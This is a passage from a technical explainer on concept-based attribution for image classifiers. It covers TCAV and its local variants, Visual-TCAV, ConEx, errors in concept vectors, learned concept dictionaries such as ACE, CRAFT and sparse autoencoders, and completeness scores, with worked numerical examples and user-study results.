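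CAVs for different concepts usually overlap. ICS scores each concept separately, so two concepts can get credit for the same part of the output.

Suppose the output is the first entry of the activation, g(a) = a1, and the activation moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so the output rises by 1. We score two CAVs, (1, 0) for "striped" and (0.8, 0.6) for "zebra-like".

| CAV | Displacement | Average slope | ICS |
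|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), "striped" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6), "zebra-like" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The scores add up to 1.64, although the output changed by only 1. Each score is correct for its own direction, but it is a mistake to read the scores as shares of the prediction, for instance by concluding that "zebra-like" accounts for 39% of it.

Completeness holds again if the CAVs are all perpendicular to one another and there are as many of them as the activation has entries. In the example, the direction perpendicular to "zebra-like" is (−0.6, 0.8). Its displacement and slope are both −0.6, so its ICS is 0.36, and the two scores sum to 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Real sets of concepts rarely meet both conditions. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often produce CAVs that are far from perpendicular. Testing ten concepts at a layer with 2,000 entries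 also leaves most directions unscored.

Forcing the CAVs to be perpendicular wouldn't solve the problem, because the adjusted vectors would no longer stand for the original concepts. Removing the part of "zebra-like" that lies along "striped" leaves (0, 1), which is whatever makes something zebra-like apart from its stripes. Adjusting "striped" instead would leave only a remainder of that concept.

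### The 78-person study

Schrouff and colleagues also tested whether concept scores help people predict what a model will do. They showed 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners 40 pictures, many of them hard cases such as a cross between a donkey and a zebra. For each picture, participants guessed whether an Inception classifier would give "zebra" as its top answer.

| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy | Agreement between participants (Cohen's kappa) |
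|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Global scores for the class | 28 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Global scores and ICS for each picture | 23 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Cohen's kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Global scores didn't help and may have done slight harm, but adding scores for the individual picture raised accuracy substantially.

Part of that gain may come from the scores revealing the answer. ICS depends on the model's output for the picture that participants were judging, so a picture the model doesn't recognise as a zebra will tend to get scores near zero. For the donkey cross, for example, every concept scored zero. A participant could guess correctly from the overall size of the scores, without learning anything about how the model uses stripes. The study could have tested this explanation by including a group that saw only a single number related to the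 model's confidence.

Local scores also helped least on the pictures that the model got wrong, where people would need help most. On those 11 pictures, accuracy was 0.74 with local scores and 0.68 without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The study covers one class of one model, and all the participants worked with machine learning. Schrouff and colleagues add that the task, which is about single pictures, may be a poor test of global explanations. Some participants also questioned whether the chosen concepts covered everything the model used, which ICS can't show.

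### Visual-TCAV

An ICS score doesn't show where in the picture the concept is. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, combine a concept score with a heat map for convolutional networks. Like Grad-CAM, their method works on the feature maps of one layer:

1. Subtract the average activation for random pictures from the average activation for concept pictures. This difference is the CAV. Average it over positions to get one weight pi for each feature map.
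2. Multiply each feature map of the new picture by its weight, add them up and replace negative values with zero. This gives a concept map that shows where the layer detects the concept.
3. Rescale the concept map to run from 0 to 1. The value 0 represents a typical picture without the concept, and 1 represents a typical picture with it.
4. Compute integrated gradients for the class logit, using feature maps filled with zeros as the baseline. Discard the negative scores.
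5. Rescale the remaining scores. For the class whose logit rises most above its baseline value, they add up to 1, and for every other class they add up to a proportionally smaller number.
6. Multiply each score by the concept map at its position and by the weight of its feature map, and add up the results. Negative weights count as zero here, and the largest weight counts as 1.

The final score for concept c and class k is

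score = Σ over positions (concept map · Σi weighti · integrated gradientsi)

For example, De Santis and colleagues examined a picture of an ox that a network had classified as a dalmatian. The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the normalised "dalmatian" logit.

The scores can still double count. Suppose a picture has one position and two feature maps, with integrated gradients of 0.7 and 0.3 after rescaling. If "stripes" has weights of 1 and 0.5, "mane" has weights of 0.5 and 1, and both concept maps are 1, then stripes score 0.85 and mane scores 0.65. These scores add up to 1.5, although the integrated gradients add up to only 1. De Santis and colleagues say that the scores aren't additive and that users can't check whether a set of concepts is exhaustive. Because the method discards negative values, it also can't distinguish a concept that counts against the class from one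 that is irrelevant.

### The planted-tag experiment

De Santis and colleagues checked their scores against networks with a planted shortcut. They took pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras and added a tag, a coloured square containing the first letter of the class, at a random size and position. They trained five networks, with tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pictures respectively.

They then tested each network on 200 pictures per class with the wrong tag. Cucumbers had a "T", taxis had a "Z" and zebras had a "C". If accuracy stayed high, the network was relying on the object, and if it fell, the network was relying on the tag.

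Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures grew. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks classified as taxis because of the "T". The Visual-TCAV score for the cucumber itself fell along with the accuracy, and the score for the "T" tag rose. The results for zebras and the "C" tag were similar.

The network trained on fully tagged pictures had learned to predict "zebra" whenever a picture had neither a "C" nor a "T" tag, whether or not it had a "Z". Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" tag a score near zero. But it couldn't show that the prediction was due to the absence of the other two tags, because it only attributes predictions to concepts that are present.

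TCAV scores were high for both objects and tags in most of the networks trained with tags, so they didn't show which mattered more. Kim and colleagues had found a close match between TCAV and their captioned networks. The planted-tag test is harder because the wrong tag competes with the object, whereas removing a caption only takes one cue away. Both experiments used the same three classes and a few networks, and compared trends instead of checking individual scores. They are good evidence that Visual-TCAV can rank a planted cue against an object, but they don't show that a score of 0.6 means 60% of the logit.

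### ConEx

TCAV and Visual-TCAV require someone to collect example pictures for every concept. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A segmentation model then searches pictures of the class for each attribute and outlines it. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of the pictures and pass a test of how well the outlined regions cover the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

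For each concept, ConEx averages the activations of 100 outlined regions that show it and subtracts the average for 100 regions that show other concepts. A concept map shows where the layer detects the concept, much as in Visual-TCAV. ConEx multiplies this map by relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), so a position scores highly only if the layer detects the concept there and the class logit depends on that position.

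To combine the concepts into one heat map, ConEx weights each by the relative drop in the class probability p when it blacks out the concept's region:

weight = (p(original picture) − p(picture without the region)) / p(original picture)

Elisha and colleagues report the best insertion and deletion results among nine methods on three networks and three datasets. They also replaced LRP with other attribution methods, which shows where the improvement comes from. The results below are percentages for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

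| Attribution method | Insertion alone | Insertion within ConEx | Deletion alone | Deletion within ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 47.5 | 57.0 | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.9 | 58.7 | 12.7 | 8.9 |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 58.4 | 59.0 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| LRP | not reported | 59.2 | not reported | 8.3 |

Higher scores are better for insertion and lower scores are better for deletion. The methods score very differently on their own but perform almost equally well within ConEx, so most of the result must come from the concept maps and weights. ConEx computes those weights by removing regions and measuring the drop in probability, much as the deletion test does, so it has a built-in advantage on that test. Its lead on a benchmark of synthetic birds, where researchers can remove individual body parts, is somewhat more independent evidence.

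The filter for concepts favours attributes that lie on the object, so it would probably discard the snow behind a husky or a tag in the corner of a picture. A faithful explanation should include such a spurious cue if the model relies on it, although Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts people recognise may reduce the influence of spurious cues on explanations. An attribute that the language model never lists can't get a score either.

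ConEx can produce CAVs and global scores for vision transformers, but it can't produce its local maps for them. Attention mixes information between patches, so the activation at one position may describe something elsewhere in the image. Visual-TCAV has the same limitation.

### Errors in the direction itself

All these methods take the CAV as given. If it points in the wrong direction, integrating the gradient more carefully won't help.

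When a direction fails to represent its concept, a common cause is too few example pictures. The last feature maps of a ResNet-50 contain 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers per picture. With 30 concept pictures and a few hundred random ones, a huge number of directions separate the two sets perfectly, and most of them have little to do with the concept. With this many numbers per picture, a linear classifier can usually separate the training pictures even with shuffled labels.

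Schrouff and colleagues reduced the number of bar pictures from 30 per activation entry to 0.1, and the ICS contrast fell from 45% to 15%. ICS is especially sensitive to errors in the CAV because they affect both the displacement and the slope. For a linear output and a path perpendicular to its boundary, ICS is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between the CAV and the weights, so if the cosine drops from 1 to 0.5, the score drops to a quarter. A low ICS can therefore mean either that the network doesn't use the concept or that the CAV is inaccurate.

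Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the example pictures helped at most layers when the baseline was the concept-forgetting one, but only slightly when it was a black image. Schrouff and colleagues also recommend comparing each CAV's accuracy on new pictures with that of CAVs trained with shuffled labels. This shows whether the layer contains the concept, but even a perfect result doesn't show whether the network uses it, as the colour example demonstrates.

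ConEx needs fewer examples because it works with 2,048 pooled weights instead of all 100,352 numbers. Elisha and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each concept vector and the activations of new regions showing the same concept. The similarity averaged 0.55 with 10 examples, 0.68 with 50 and 0.71 with 200, so using more than 50 examples added little.

Even when trained on many pictures, a CAV can learn the wrong concept if something else always appears with the intended one. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits. Sorting unrelated pictures is an easy way to check what a CAV has learned. To avoid this problem when collecting pictures of basketball hoops, Schrouff and colleagues discarded those that also showed the wooden floor.

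For closely related concepts, Kim and colleagues train the classifier on one concept against the others, such as striped against dotted and meshed textures, instead of against random pictures. This relative CAV leaves out much of what the textures have in common. A high score therefore means that the class depends on being striped as opposed to dotted or meshed, and it may be weak evidence about whether texture matters at all.

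The classifier can also choose a misleading direction even when the pictures are fine. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Navigating Neural Space* that it is trained to find the direction that best separates the two sets, which may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activation. The difference comes from distractors, signals unrelated to the concept, which the classifier learns to cancel.

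Suppose an activation has two entries. The concept adds 1 to the first entry, and a distractor such as brightness adds the same random amount n to both:

a = (s + n, n), where s is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't

If n varies a lot, the first entry alone predicts the concept poorly. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives exactly s, so the best classifier uses the direction (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length 1. But adding the concept moves the activation in the direction (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the classifier's direction.

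The effect on the scores can be severe:

| Output g(a) | True effect of adding the concept | Slope along the classifier's CAV | Slope along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| a2 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| a1 + a2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the output doesn't depend on the concept, yet TCAV would indicate that the concept lowers the output for every image. In the third row, the output does depend on the concept, but TCAV wouldn't detect this. The classifier is perfectly accurate in both cases, so checking its accuracy wouldn't reveal either error.

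Pahde and colleagues propose pattern-based CAVs, which model how the concept changes the activation instead of how best to detect the concept. They report that these CAVs align better with the true concept direction. According to De Santis and colleagues, pattern-based CAVs are mathematically equivalent to the difference of averages in Visual-TCAV. In the example, the distractor has the same average in both sets of pictures, so subtracting the averages cancels it and leaves (1, 0).

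The cancellation fails if the concept pictures also tend to be brighter. If n is 0.5 higher in them on average, the difference of averages is (1.5, 0.5), and an output that depends only on the second entry again wrongly gets credit. The classifier would still give (1, −1), so neither way of computing the CAV gives the right answer.

Better pictures are the more direct remedy. When Elisha and colleagues built CAVs from outlined regions instead of whole pictures, the CAVs' average similarity to new regions showing the concept rose from 0.59 to 0.68 across three networks. The CAVs also aligned more closely with the gradients of the class logits, which Elisha and colleagues count as a second sign of quality. That measure is less convincing, because an accurate CAV for a concept the network ignores, such as colour in the bars experiment, should not align with the gradient at all.

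## Scoring the concepts of a learned dictionary

A concept activation vector can only test a concept that someone has thought of and collected pictures for. A concept dictionary is a set of directions that an algorithm learns from the network's own activations, and people look at the results afterward to work out what each direction stands for. To learn one, researchers run many pictures through the lower part of the network, h, and stack the activations as the rows of a matrix A. They then look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

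A ≈ U · Vᵀ

Each column of V is a concept direction, and each row of U holds one picture's concept coefficients. Each row of the product is therefore the weighted sum from the first section.

### Clustering picture segments

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method called ACE. It learns the concepts of one class from about 50 of its pictures:

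1. Cut each picture into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Resize every segment to the network's input size and record its activation at one layer.
3. Group similar activations with k-means clustering, and discard segments that lie far from the centre of their cluster.
4. Treat each cluster as a concept and compute its TCAV score.

"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" applied ACE to 100 classes of the Inception-V3 image classifier. For police vans, the lettering mattered but the asphalt didn't. For basketball, the players' jerseys scored higher than the ball, and 48 of 50 inspected training pictures contained a jersey.

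To check the scores, they added and removed segments in order of their concept's importance. Adding the top five concepts recovered about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had got right. They also scattered segments of the top four concepts randomly on a blank picture. For 20 of the classes, the network still gave the right answer more than 80% of the time, so it needs very little of the object's overall shape for those classes.

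Two drawbacks of ACE are that a segment can belong to only one cluster and that a small segment enlarged to full size may look like nothing in the training data. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) adds that the segmentation doesn't depend on the network, so the clusters describe regions of the image more than the network's internal concepts. It makes the same objection to CONE-SHAP, a later version of ACE that replaces the TCAV score with SHAP.

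The discarding step is a problem when explaining a single prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues want to drop grass that appears in only one police-van picture. That is reasonable when explaining the class, but if the network misclassified that picture, the grass could be the reason.

### Factorising the activations

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduces ICE, which uses the last feature maps of a convolutional network instead of segments. The vector of values at each position becomes one row of A. ICE then applies non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative entries in U or V, so every activation is a sum of parts with nothing subtracted.

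They tested whether people could recognise the resulting concepts. Each of 157 participants saw pictures with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of examples matched it, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and dataset | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81% | 79% | 57% |

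Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. NMF was clearly better than PCA in all three cases, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. PCA's dictionary came closest to reproducing the network's predictions but was the hardest for people to interpret.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF, but on random crops of the pictures. Networks are often trained on crops, so these should be closer to the training data than ACE's segments are. CRAFT averages the activations over positions before factorising them, so grass is the same concept at the top of a picture as at the bottom. It learns from every picture that the network assigns to the class, including misclassified ones. For a new picture, CRAFT keeps V fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that best fit the activation.

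When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the largest coefficients and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. In a test where people had to find the odd one out among five crops, this raised the accuracy of non-experts from 61% to 67%. For machine-learning experts, the increase from 70% to 75% wasn't statistically significant.

### Different constraints on the same problem

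Fel and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that all these methods minimise the same squared error, ‖A − U·Vᵀ‖², and differ only in their constraints. Sparse autoencoders, which came to vision models later, fit the same description.

| Factorisation | Constraint | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each row of U has one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0 | ACE |
| PCA | The directions are perpendicular and the coefficients uncorrelated | A variant of ICE |
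| NMF | U and V have no negative entries | ICE, CRAFT |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A small network computes U from A, with few nonzero coefficients per row | Recent vision dictionaries |

These constraints affect what an explanation can express. If a picture shows a zebra's stripes and its mane, k-means must assign the activation to a single cluster, while NMF can give both concepts a positive coefficient. PCA can also use both, but it may subtract concepts and reconstruct negative activations, which a ReLU never produces. PCA can also miss a concept that hardly varies. If every dog picture contains a dog's head, the head adds little to the variance within the class.

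Fel and colleagues compared three of the factorisations on the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each.

| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of coefficients that are zero (higher is sparser) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Change in the concepts between subsets of the data (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
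| Distance between the real and reconstructed distributions (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from a reconstruction to the nearest real activation (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

They chose NMF as the best compromise, and the table supports that for this network. NMF reconstructs almost as well as PCA, and its concepts change much less when the data change. But all three reconstruction errors are large, so the dictionary misses a good part of each activation.

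A low error doesn't make a dictionary unique either. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and the logit is the sum of its two entries.

| Concept directions | Coefficients | Contributions to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly without negative numbers, and both sets of contributions add up to the logit of 3. The first concept has the same direction in both dictionaries, but it is the more important concept in the first row and the less important one in the second, because a concept's score always depends on the rest of the dictionary.

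### Attribution on the coefficients

Concept attribution applies an attribution method to the logit as a function of the coefficients, where g is again the upper part of the network:

G(u) = g(u·Vᵀ) = g(u1·v1 + … + uk·vk)

The table below gives the methods in this form. Here u′ is a baseline, usually all zeros, and m is a random mask that multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1.

| Method | Score of concept i |
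|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂G/∂ui |
| Gradient × input | ui · ∂G/∂ui |
| Integrated gradients | (ui − u′i) · ∫ ∂G/∂ui dt, taken at u′ + t(u − u′) for t from 0 to 1 |
| Occlusion | G(u) − G(u with ui set to 0) |
| RISE | Average of G(u masked by m) when mi = 1 |
| Total Sobol index | Average variance of G when only mi varies, divided by the variance when all of m varies |

By the chain rule, ∂G/∂ui is the slope of g in the direction vi, which is the derivative that TCAV uses. Fel and colleagues therefore classify ACE and ICE as gradient methods. They classify CRAFT as a Sobol method and derive concept versions of seven other attribution methods, including SmoothGrad, VarGrad and HSIC.

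Their label for ICE is a little too narrow. ICE does use the slope as a concept's global importance, but when it explains a single picture, it lists both the slope and the amount of the concept. Multiplying the two gives gradient × input.

Using coefficients also removes the double counting that affects separate CAVs. In the earlier example, the activation was (1, 0) and the output was its first entry, 1. The CAVs "striped", (1, 0), and "zebra-like", (0.8, 0.6), got scores of 1 and 0.64. If these two directions form a dictionary, the activation is one unit of "striped" and none of "zebra-like", so their contributions are 1 and 0, which add up to the output.

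### The penultimate layer

If the dictionary describes the penultimate layer, g is just a linear map with weights W and a constant b. The logit is then

y = b + c1 + c2 + … + ck, where ci = ui · (viᵀW)

The slope viᵀW is how much one unit of the concept adds to the logit, and ci is the concept's contribution. This is the investment model from the first section with concepts in place of investments.

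Suppose a zebra stands in long grass, and the dictionary contains "stripes", "mane" and "hooves". The coefficients are u = (2, 1, 0), since the hooves are hidden. The slopes are (1, 1.5, 4) and b = 0, so the logit is 2 + 1.5 + 0 = 3.5. Every method reduces to a short formula:

| Method | Formula | Stripes, mane, hooves |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | viᵀW | (1, 1.5, 4) |
| VarGrad | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
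| Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion | ci | (2, 1.5, 0) |
| RISE | b + (c1 + … + ck + ci)/2 | (2.75, 2.5, 1.75) |
| Total Sobol index | ci² / (c1² + … + ck²) | (0.64, 0.36, 0) |

The gradient ranks the hooves first, although the picture shows none, because it measures sensitivity and ignores how much of a concept is present. RISE gives the hooves a score of 1.75 because of the other two concepts, but still ranks all three in the same order as their contributions.

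VarGrad gives every concept zero, as it did for the two investments, so it can't rank anything at this layer.

The appendix of Fel and colleagues' paper gives a formula for integrated gradients with an extra factor of one half. In the example, this formula would give scores of (1, 0.75, 0), which add up to 1.75, while the logit rises by 3.5 from the zero baseline. Completeness requires the two to be equal, so the factor must be a mistake. It appears to come from differentiating G(t·u) with respect to u, which brings in an extra t, whose average from 0 to 1 is one half. The method needs the derivative of G at the point t·u instead. The factor is the same for every concept, so it doesn't change the ranking.

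### Squared contributions

The Sobol formula follows from the definition. The masked logit is b + m1·c1 + … + mk·ck. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so varying mi alone gives a variance of ci²/12. Varying the whole mask gives the sum of these terms, and the factors of 1/12 cancel in the ratio of the two variances.

Squaring removes the sign. If the third concept in the example were instead "saddle", with a coefficient of 1 and a slope of −3, the contributions would be (2, 1.5, −3) and the Sobol scores would be (0.26, 0.15, 0.59). "Saddle" would get the highest score, with no indication that it counts against "zebra". NMF doesn't prevent this, because W can contain negative weights even when U and V don't. HSIC with the product similarity has the same problem at this layer, since it is also proportional to ci².

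A squared score is fine for finding the concepts that matter most in either direction, but it can be badly misleading when used to explain why the logit is high. Taking the sign of the slope from viᵀW fixes this with almost no extra computation.

### Concept insertion and deletion

Fel and colleagues adapt the insertion, deletion and muFidelity tests by setting concept coefficients to zero where the original versions remove pixels. In the example with the hidden hooves, deletion gives these logits:

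| Order of removal | Logit after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input: stripes, mane, hooves | 3.5, 1.5, 0, 0 | 3.25 |
| Gradient: hooves, mane, stripes | 3.5, 3.5, 2, 0 | 7.25 |

Each removal counts as one step in the area calculation. For insertion, the two numbers swap, and the higher one is better. The gradient's muFidelity is about −1 because the gradient gives its largest score to the concept whose removal has no effect.

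*CRAFT* had already used concept insertion and deletion to compare Sobol indices with TCAV scores on more than 100,000 images. The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves in both tests. Fel, Picard and colleagues attribute this partly to noisy gradients, but the example shows that a gradient can do badly even without noise.

Fel and colleagues then prove two theorems about the penultimate layer:

- Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE give the best possible results for concept deletion and insertion. So does any method that ranks the concepts in the order of their contributions ci.
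- The same four methods have a muFidelity of 1, the maximum. So does any method whose scores have the form α·ci + β with α greater than 0.

The paper proves the first theorem with matroid theory, which studies when a greedy choice is optimal, but the idea is simple. If we keep n concepts, the logit is b plus their contributions, so it is highest when we keep the n concepts with the largest contributions. This holds for every n, so ranking the concepts by contribution is optimal at every step. The same argument works in reverse for deletion.

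The second theorem holds because removing a set of concepts lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their contributions. For RISE, it holds only if every removed set also has the same size, because RISE adds a constant to each concept's score, which inflates the totals of larger sets regardless of what they contain. In the zebra example, RISE's muFidelity over all eight subsets is only 0.90.

### How far the theorems reach

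Both theorems depend on a linear head. Suppose we add a third concept, which the network ignores, to the earlier function min(1, u1 + u2) for "stripes" and "mane" at (1, 1). Gradient × input and occlusion give all three concepts a score of 0, so their scores don't separate the useful concepts from the unused one. Integrated gradients and RISE rank the unused concept last. The four "optimal" methods therefore disagree even on this slightly nonlinear function.

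The theorems are also about the logit of one class, and a ranking that is optimal for the logit can be wrong for the probability. If "brown and white fur" adds 2 to the logit for "St Bernard" but 3 to the logit for another breed, removing the concept could raise the probability of "St Bernard".

The tests are also somewhat circular, because they set coefficients to zero and record the logit, which is how occlusion scores a concept. For a linear function the effects add up, so a method that measures them one at a time must do best on these tests. The proofs are correct and give a good reason not to use the plain gradient at this layer. But they don't show whether the dictionary contains the right concepts, or whether a direction labelled "mane" corresponds closely to manes.

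### Choosing the layer

ACE, ICE and CRAFT usually work on a late layer. Fel and colleagues tested this choice by applying eight concept-attribution methods at four successive blocks of a ResNet-50. On average, deletion, insertion and muFidelity improved toward the end of the network. The last block also scored best on the extraction measures.

This is partly expected, because g contains less of the network when the layer is closer to the output. With a linear head, removing one concept can't change the effect of another. A better result at the last layer can therefore come with a less informative explanation, which describes how the network weighs "stripes" against "mane" but not how it computed either.

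Late layers can also merge concepts, because a classifier tends to bring all pictures of a class close together by its last layers. Fel, Picard and colleagues go back to earlier layers for this reason when a concept is unclear. A user who wants fine-grained concepts may well choose a different layer from one who wants faithful scores.

### Grouping pictures by their main concept

Scores for single pictures can show that a network recognises one class in several ways. Fel and colleagues compute integrated gradients for the NMF concepts of every picture in a class and note which concept scores highest. A concept's prevalence is how often it scores highest, and its reliability is the network's accuracy on those pictures. They also plot the pictures so that those with similar concept scores lie close together, and call the resulting groups the network's strategies.

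For "lemon", the texture of the peel ranked first in 90% of the pictures, while a pile of round, yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%. The plot also helped explain mistakes, including the orange from the first section. A cathedral roof was also misclassified as a lemon, apparently because it was shaped like a lemon wedge.

*CRAFT* describes a similar case, in which a ResNet-50 classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants". People often wear ski pants when they clear snow from a driveway, so many of the training pictures of shovels would have included them.

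Such groups are useful for finding pictures to look at, but they simplify a lot. Contributions of 2 and 1.9 count as the same strategy as contributions of 2 and 0. A reliability of 40% also doesn't prove that the concept causes the errors, since pictures of piled-up fruit may be hard for other reasons. And people name the concepts by looking at examples, so they might see a wedge where the network responds to an edge.

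### Predicting the network's decisions

Fel, Picard and colleagues tested whether dictionary concepts help people understand a classifier. Participants studied pictures with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its decisions on new pictures. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over three sessions.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
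| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Saliency map | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT, concepts and heat maps | 94% | 86% | 52% |

CRAFT helped a great deal on the first task, which involved a biased classifier. On leaves, which untrained people find hard to tell apart, it was only one point ahead of a plain saliency map. On the foxes, no explanation helped, and most seem to have hurt. Dictionary concepts work well when the classifier relies on something people can easily recognise once they see it, and the fox results suggest that it doesn't always do so.

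### Sparse autoencoders for vision

In ACE's successors, NMF learns a small dictionary for each class. A sparse autoencoder can learn tens of thousands of concepts for all classes at once, with only a few active at a time. Its encoder turns an activation into coefficients, and its linear decoder, whose weights are the concept directions, approximately reconstructs the activation from those coefficients.

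Ordinary SAEs can learn noticeably different concepts each time they are trained. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes a more stable kind, in which each concept direction must be a weighted average of real activations. The paper reports that this SAE separates the ears, face, body and paws of a rabbit.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE of this kind on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabeled pictures. Their dictionary has 32,000 concepts, of which about 8 are active for each token, and it accounts for more than 88% of the variance in the activations. They then examined linear maps that use DINOv2's activations to classify pictures, outline objects or estimate depth.

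Because these maps are linear, the penultimate-layer formula applies. Fel, Wang and colleagues score a concept by its average coefficient times its slope, and cite the 2023 theorem to call this the canonical measure of importance. This seems sensible for summarizing a whole task. The coefficients are never negative and the slope is fixed, so a concept's contributions can't have opposite signs and cancel in the average.

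But the theorem is about single predictions, and an average over tokens can hide how much a concept matters to any one of them. A concept that contributes 10 to one token in a hundred and nothing to the others gets the same average score as one that contributes 0.1 to every token, even though the first may decide the result for the rare token.

The scores showed that classification unexpectedly relied on what Fel, Wang and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active everywhere except on the object. A heat map of such a concept would highlight the background, so a viewer could easily conclude that the network was using it to classify the image. Classification also drew on more of the dictionary than the other two tasks did.

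The same work raises doubts about the dictionary's basic assumption that a concept is a direction that can extend without limit. It suggests that DINOv2 may instead represent a token as a mixture of typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. A concept would then be a region around an example. The contributions would still add up, but a coefficient twice as large might not mean twice as much of the concept.

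Checking what an SAE concept means is also difficult. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) explains that a proper test often needs pictures that differ in only one attribute. A set of bird pictures with swapped attributes comes close, but it was designed for a different kind of model. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats SAE concepts as hypotheses to test with controlled experiments, which is safer than trusting a label based on a few examples.

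Outside vision, researchers can sometimes define the concepts in advance. *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a time-series classifier whose concepts are logical statements, such as "the temperature reaches 25 degrees within ten minutes and then stays above 22 for an hour". It applies integrated gradients to these concepts in the usual way. Nobody has to guess what a concept means, although a long formula can be hard to follow.

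### Building the dictionary into the network

In the methods above, the network never uses the dictionary. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaCT* that this makes the importance scores only approximate. They put an SAE inside the network and pass only its reconstruction to the later layers, so no part of the logit can bypass the concepts.

The other layers are of a special type called B-cos. A unit with weight vector w of length 1 and input x has the output

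(w · x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where cos(w, x) is the cosine of the angle between them and B is a fixed number. There is no constant term. For any one input, the cosines are just numbers, so each layer acts like a matrix multiplying its input. The product of these matrices gives one weight per concept, and weight times coefficient gives contributions that add up exactly to the logit. This works from any layer. In one example, an early "yellow" concept contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.

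Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that these contributions outperform existing importance measures and that accuracy on ImageNet stays competitive. However, FaCT requires a different network architecture, so it can't explain an ordinary classifier that someone already uses.

Contributions can also sum exactly to the output without showing how each input affects it. For example, in a B-cos unit with B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The contributions are 1.8 for x1 and 0 for x2. But if x2 were 0, the cosine would be 1 and the output would be 3. So x2 lowers the output by 1.2 but gets a score of 0, because its effect is included in the weight on x1.

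## Checking concept scores for coverage and against interventions

Even when a concept scores high, the listed concepts may cover only a small part of what the network uses, and changing that concept in the world may not change the output as the score suggests.

### How much of the network the concepts cover

Ten concepts can all score highly for "zebra" and still not be enough to tell a zebra from a horse. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, test this by letting the network see only the concepts:

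1. Divide each input into parts, such as patches of a picture or runs of ten words. Measure how closely each part's activation matches each concept direction, and set low values to zero.
2. Train a small network to turn these values back into a full activation.
3. Feed that activation into the unchanged upper part of the original network and measure the accuracy.

They call the result the completeness score:

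η = (accuracy from the concepts − chance accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

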